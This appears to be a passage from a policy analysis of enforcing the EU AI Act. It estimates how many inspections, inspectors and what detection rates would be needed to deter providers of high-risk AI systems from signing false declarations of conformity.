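Inspecting the imaginary hiring tool took 16 days of technical work. How many such inspections the EU needs depends on their purpose. A few hundred would show how common false declarations are. To deter companies from signing false declarations, the chance of detection must be high enough that the risk outweighs the savings from not complying. Finding the most harmful systems depends mainly on good leads.

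### Measuring how many declarations are false

To measure prevalence, authorities have to pick systems at random. The number of checks they need is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

where *p* is the share of false declarations, *m* is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. Nobody knows *p* in advance, so the cautious choice is 50%, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of five percentage points, that means 385 checks.

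The number of checks needed for a given level of precision hardly depends on the size of the market, so one sample could serve the whole EU, at about 14 checks per Member State. If each of the 27 countries wanted its own equally precise figure, they would need up to 10,400 checks in total. If checking one system takes 16 working days and an inspector works 200 days a year, the shared sample would occupy 31 inspectors for one year.

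These figures assume that inspectors find every fault. If they find only half of the false declarations, a measured rate of 10% means a true rate of 20%, and the margin of error doubles too. Authorities could estimate how much they miss by having a second team re-examine some of the systems that passed, although both teams may overlook the same well-hidden fault.

A smaller sample is enough to find out whether any systems are non-compliant. If 5% are, 59 perfect checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If each check catches only half the faults, the same chance requires 119 checks. An authority that inspects 20 systems and finds nothing wrong has learned little, because even with perfect checks this would happen 36% of the time if 5% of systems were non-compliant.

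Random sampling also requires a list of systems. *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026) reports that the Commission will not set up the database of high-risk systems until mid-to-late 2027. Even then, a sample from the database will not cover providers that should have registered but did not.

### What it takes to deter a false declaration

The economist Gary Becker analysed crime in 1968 as a choice between a gain and a risk of punishment. Applied to declarations of conformity, a company that thinks only about money will comply if

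*c* × *s* × *F* > *g*

where *c* is the yearly coverage, *s* the sensitivity of a check, *F* the fine and *g* the yearly gain from not complying. With a coverage of 2% and a sensitivity of 50%, the yearly chance of detection is 1%. A fine of €15 million then has an expected cost of €150,000 a year. For a small company with a turnover of €5 million, the AI Act caps the fine at 3% of turnover, or €150,000, so the expected cost is only €1,500.

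Whether €1,500 is enough depends on what compliance costs, and published estimates differ by a factor of more than 30. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) puts the cost at up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI. That is roughly €7,000 for a system with the Commission's assumed average development cost of €170,000. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* reports on research that the Commission had ordered, and its percentage would come to €29,000 for the same system. The higher figure matches the cost of all five groups of requirements. The Commission left out accuracy and robustness testing, which it expected any competent developer to do anyway, and human oversight, which the system's users pay for.

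The same research produced the highest estimate, which the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* reports as €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year for a company with 50 employees and one product. Much of the disagreement is about the quality management system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) quotes Ben Mueller, an analyst who included the system in his own estimate and said it costs hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI already had such a system, so counting it would be "misleading". Their claim is plausible for a maker of medical devices but much less so for a start-up selling its first hiring tool.

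The next table shows how likely detection would have to be, each year, for the maximum fine alone to outweigh these costs.

| Company | Maximum fine | Expected yearly fine at 1% detection | Detection needed if cheating saves €7,000 | If it saves €29,000 | If it saves €216,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small company, turnover €5 million | €150,000 | €1,500 | 4.7% | 19% | Impossible |
| Small mid-cap, turnover €150 million | €4.5 million | €45,000 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 4.8% |
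| Large company, turnover €500 million | €15 million | €150,000 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

At the highest cost estimate, even certain detection would not deter the small company, because the fine would be lower than the saving. For the large company, a 1% chance of detection is enough in two of the three cases.

The table overstates the incentive to sign a false declaration in two ways. First, it treats the saving as yearly, although a company pays much of the cost only once and could face an inspection every year. Over five years, a yearly chance of 1% adds up to 4.9%, which raises the small company's expected fine to about €7,350, just above the lowest cost estimate. Second, a company that signs a false declaration rarely saves the whole cost of compliance. The hiring tool's provider, for example, skipped a bias examination that might have taken two weeks.

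However, authorities must consider a company's size and intent, so many fines will be below the maximum. The Commission also expects compliance to cost about a third more where harmonised standards are missing, though it bases this on a small survey. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticises other Commission cost figures, calling the savings promised from the 2026 amendment "overly simplistic and one-sided".

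### Losses other than the fine

A company caught with a false declaration may also lose sales, customers and lawsuits. If *L* stands for these losses, the condition becomes *c* × *s* × (*F* + *L*) > *g*. Suppose the small company earns half its turnover from the hiring tool and has to withdraw it for six months. It loses €1.25 million in sales, more than eight times the maximum fine. At a 1% chance of detection, the expected loss rises from €1,500 to €14,000 a year, although the lost profit would be smaller. The power to take a product off the market therefore probably deters small companies more than the fine does.

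Publicity adds to the loss, because the AI Office must publish its decisions on non-compliance with the company's name and any penalty, according to the amended text on the Future of Life Institute's website. The Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses an inspection or withholds information. A company with an annual turnover of €1 billion would pay at most about €137,000 a day. These payments make stalling expensive, but they apply only to companies the AI Office supervises.

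Lawsuits could deter a provider even if inspectors never visit. In Burnat and Davidson's model, liability for actual harm gives the provider a reason to reduce harm no matter how little evidence the authority can obtain. But someone still has to discover the harm and prove its cause, which rejected applicants can rarely do.

Risk-based selection also improves deterrence. Suppose 10% of declarations are false and officials are five times as likely to inspect a false declaration as a true one. With the same 2% coverage, they would inspect about 7% of the false declarations and detect half of those. The yearly chance of detecting a false declaration would rise from 1% to 3.6%.

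Deterrence does not work on a provider that sincerely believes its system complies. Clear standards and advice would do more to bring such a provider into compliance than a higher fine.

### Finding the systems that do most harm

Suppose 7,000 high-risk systems are on the market, 50 of them do serious harm, and an inspection has a 50% chance of detecting a harmful system. Inspecting a random 2% of the systems each year would find one harmful system every two years on average. If officials could instead draw up a list of 300 suspect systems that included 30 of the 50, inspecting the whole list would find 15.

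The result depends almost entirely on the list. Officials can rank systems by how many people they affect and how hard the decisions are to reverse, which puts a hiring tool with 400 corporate customers far above one with three. They also need signs that something is wrong. In Burnat and Davidson's model, incident reports help because they give the authority evidence that the provider does not control. But under the AI Act, the provider has to report serious incidents, so a dishonest provider can leave them unreported. Reports from employers, schools and hospitals would be more independent.

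Like other targeted checks, these inspections would not measure prevalence.

### How many high-risk systems there are

Without a working register, estimates of the number of systems rely on surveys and assumptions. In 2021 the Commission expected 5 to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. In a later study funded by the Bavarian government, the appliedAI Institute for Europe used a language model to classify what the products of 628 German AI start-ups do, based on public descriptions, and lawyers reviewed the results. The institute excluded 69 companies it could not classify and found that 142 of the remaining 559 (25.4%) had at least one high-risk use.

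The institute concludes that the Commission's range does not apply to German AI start-ups, but the two figures measure different things. The institute counted a company as high-risk if any one of its uses was, and the start-ups had 2,451 uses in total, about four each. If each of the 142 high-risk companies had only one high-risk use, about 6% of all the uses would be high-risk, which is within the Commission's range. The institute's figure is still useful for planning inspections because it suggests how many companies will have to sign declarations.

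The Commission used a rougher method in 2025 to estimate how many companies would benefit from simpler rules. It started with the EU's roughly 1.57 million companies that have between 10 and 249 employees and counted 13.5% of them as AI users. It then assumed that a third of the users also develop AI and that a tenth of those developers make something high-risk, which gives about 7,000 companies. The weakest assumption is that a third of users develop AI, because most businesses that use AI probably buy it. If only a tenth of users develop it, the total falls to 2,100. If a third do, but the share of developers making something high-risk is the German figure of 25.4%, the total rises to 18,000.

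These totals leave out companies with fewer than ten employees, large companies and providers outside the EU, so a realistic range for planning is perhaps 2,000 to 20,000 providers, some with several systems.

### From systems to inspectors

The number of inspectors needed is the number of assessments a year multiplied by the days each one takes, divided by the days an inspector works in a year. If a full assessment takes 60 days and an inspector works 200 days a year, 100 assessments a year require 100 × 60 / 200 = 30 inspectors. The 60 days are an assumption that covers technical work, preparation, hearings, legal drafting and a second opinion. If the average were 16 days, eight inspectors would be enough. An average of 120 days, which assumes complex systems whose providers contest every finding, would require 60 inspectors.

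The following table uses the same 60 days and assumes one system per provider. Its first row scales up the number of German start-ups, 142, in proportion to the EU's population.

| Basis for the estimate | Providers | Inspectors to cover 2% a year | Inspectors to cover 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk start-ups only | 750 | 5 | 23 |
| Commission's method, if a tenth of AI users develop it | 2,100 | 13 | 63 |
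| Commission's method as published | 7,000 | 42 | 210 |
| Same, with the German share of high-risk companies | 18,000 | 108 | 540 |

In 2021 the Commission expected supervision to require 1 to 25 full-time staff per Member State, depending on what each country already had. That is 27 to 675 people across the 27 countries. With 675 people, authorities could cover 10% of systems even in the last row, but only if nearly everyone worked on inspections, and these staff also have to advise companies, handle complaints and coordinate with other authorities. A country with one official could complete about three full assessments a year if that person did nothing else.

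One hundred assessments of AI systems would also be a lot compared with existing market surveillance. Orgalim's *The European Product Act* (2026) notes that many Member States carry out fewer than 500 checks a year across all products, and most of those checks are much quicker.

The European Commission estimated in its 2025 proposal that the AI Office would need 53 full-time staff for its new tasks, 38 of them additional. If 40 of the 53 did only inspections, and each inspection took 60 days of staff time, they could complete about 133 a year. It is unknown whether that would be a large share of the systems they supervise. The Commission plans to judge progress by counting those systems and the providers that ask to use its regulatory sandbox, a test environment. Neither count would measure how many systems the office had inspected or how many declarations were false.

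### Ways to raise the chance of detection

Hiring more inspectors is one way to increase detection. The table compares other measures, using figures of 7,000 systems and €100,000 per inspector per year where needed.

| Measure | Rough cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Request and screen every provider's documents | 18 inspectors, at half a day per file | Faulty paperwork pointed to 42% of the electronics with banned levels of substances |
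| Audit a random sample of 385 | 31 inspectors | Repeat measurements, with other changes, made auditors in Gujarat more honest |
| Share test data and facilities | The cost of building them once instead of 27 times | German laboratories compared 122 COVID-19 tests on one set of samples |
| Give inspectors AI tools | Probably low per system | Used to classify start-ups, but untested on false declarations |
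| Reward whistleblowers | A share of the fine | Untested under the AI Act |
| Give researchers access | Low for authorities | University teams exposed Volkswagen's emissions and New York's missing audits |
| Recover costs from offenders | None for taxpayers if the company pays | Too new to judge |
| Require outside assessment of every system | €21–53 million, paid by providers | Probably catches honest mistakes, less often fraud |

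Document screening looks surprisingly effective compared with thorough inspection. A quick document review that covers every system and catches one in ten false declarations has a 10% chance of detecting any given one. Thorough inspections that catch eight in ten but cover only 2% of systems have a 1.6% chance, and they need more than twice as many staff.

A quick review catches only the same kind of fault every time. Reviewers will probably notice in the first year if a company omits the bias examination from its file, but they may miss a convincing fake report every year. Screening therefore also needs some deeper inspections that companies cannot predict.

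Regular bulk checks may also prompt companies to meet simple requirements. The Brussels Times reports that 91% of the online marketplaces in the 2026 product safety sweep had registered with the EU's warning portal and named a contact for authorities, up from 53% a year earlier. There was no comparison group, so other pressure on the marketplaces may explain the rise.

AI tools could make screening cheaper. Orgalim supports using web crawlers to find non-compliant listings and welcomes one that the Commission is developing for all national authorities. A similar crawler could compare providers' advertising with the exemptions they claim in the AI database. But public descriptions don't always contain enough information. The appliedAI Institute for Europe, for example, could not classify 69 start-ups. Providers can also use a language model to make their files look complete.

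Shared testing is the easiest measure to justify. If building a good set of test job applications takes 100 working days, 27 authorities would need 2,700 days to each build their own, or more than 13 inspector-years. The market surveillance regulation already lets the Commission designate its own laboratories as EU testing facilities where capacity is short. A shared facility would also make it easier to keep some test data secret from providers. However, if the shared tests missed a problem, every country relying on them would miss it too.

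### Tips from inside and outside the company

Rewards might persuade more employees to report false declarations, but a share of the fine is a poor incentive in small companies. Ten per cent of a €150,000 fine is €15,000, hardly enough to compensate someone who loses their job, whereas ten per cent of a €15 million fine is €1.5 million. The fines that the AI Office collects go into the EU budget, so rewards would need money from elsewhere or a change in the law. Legal protection and quick follow-up by the authority are likely to matter more to employees of small providers.

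Researchers cost authorities little and choose their own questions, but a hiring tool's provider can refuse to give them an account or forbid testing in its terms of use. Burnat and Davidson note that restrictions on automated access at X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta have blocked outside checks that transparency rules rely on. The amendment lets the AI Office appoint independent experts and auditors for the systems it supervises. These appointees would have access, but they would examine what the office asked them to and might not run tests that a university team would have tried out of curiosity.

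### Who pays for the checks

The AI Office may reclaim the full cost of its supervision, including staff, from companies it finds do not comply. At €100,000 per inspector per year, a 60-day assessment costs €30,000. If 20 of 100 assessments found a breach, the office could recover €600,000 of the €3 million it had spent. Cost recovery can therefore cover only part of a budget, especially for random audits, most of which should find nothing. It does increase deterrence for small companies, because a €30,000 bill on top of a maximum fine of €150,000 raises the penalty by a fifth.

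A fee on every registered system would raise money more predictably. At €500 a year, 7,000 systems would bring in €3.5 million, enough for about 117 full assessments. Honest providers would pay for the supervision of dishonest ones, but they would gain some protection from competitors that save money by cheating. But the fee might give providers another reason not to register their systems.

Requiring a notified body to assess every system would put the whole cost on providers. The Commission expected a review of the technical documentation to take one to two and a half days and cost €3,000 to €7,500 per system, plus audits of the company's quality management. For 7,000 systems, the document reviews alone would cost €21 million to €53 million. The same money would pay for full 60-day assessments of 10 to 25% of the systems. An outside reviewer with two days would catch missing sections and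 obvious misunderstandings, but would probably accept a six-page report of a bias examination that nobody ran. The money would expose more deliberately false declarations if it were spent on inspectors, but governments would then have to raise it and could cut it in the next budget.

### A programme for 7,000 systems

A combination of measures could serve all three aims. The inspection times below are those used so far.

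| Task | Systems per year | Days per system | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen every provider's documents | 7,000 | 0.5 | 18 |
| Audit a random sample | 385 | 16 | 31 |
| Inspect the most worrying systems | 300 | 60 | 90 |
| Total | | | 139 |

That is about five inspectors per Member State, well within the Commission's range, and would cost about €14 million a year. By comparison, the Commission expected providers to spend €100 million to €500 million on compliance.

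If officials were five times as likely to pick a false declaration for the 300 full inspections, and inspectors found half the faults they looked for, a company with convincing paperwork would have about a 10% chance of being caught each year. For the small company with a turnover of €5 million, the expected fine would be up to €15,000 a year. This exceeds the lowest estimate of compliance costs but not the middle one, so deterrence would still depend partly on the threat of losing sales.

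With 18,000 systems, fully inspecting the same share would require about 310 inspectors in all, with no change in the size of the random sample. The total depends more on the time per inspection than on the sample size, since doubling the 60 days per inspection would add 90 inspectors.

Governments would also have to pool their staff, because five generalists in each of 27 countries could not maintain expertise in hiring, education, credit and border control. A binding minimum, like the one for cars, would discourage countries from leaving the work to their neighbours. Orgalim points out that the Commission can already set the frequency of checks and the number of samples for products in which authorities keep finding serious breaches or specific risks. Authorities would first have to check enough AI systems to find such a pattern.
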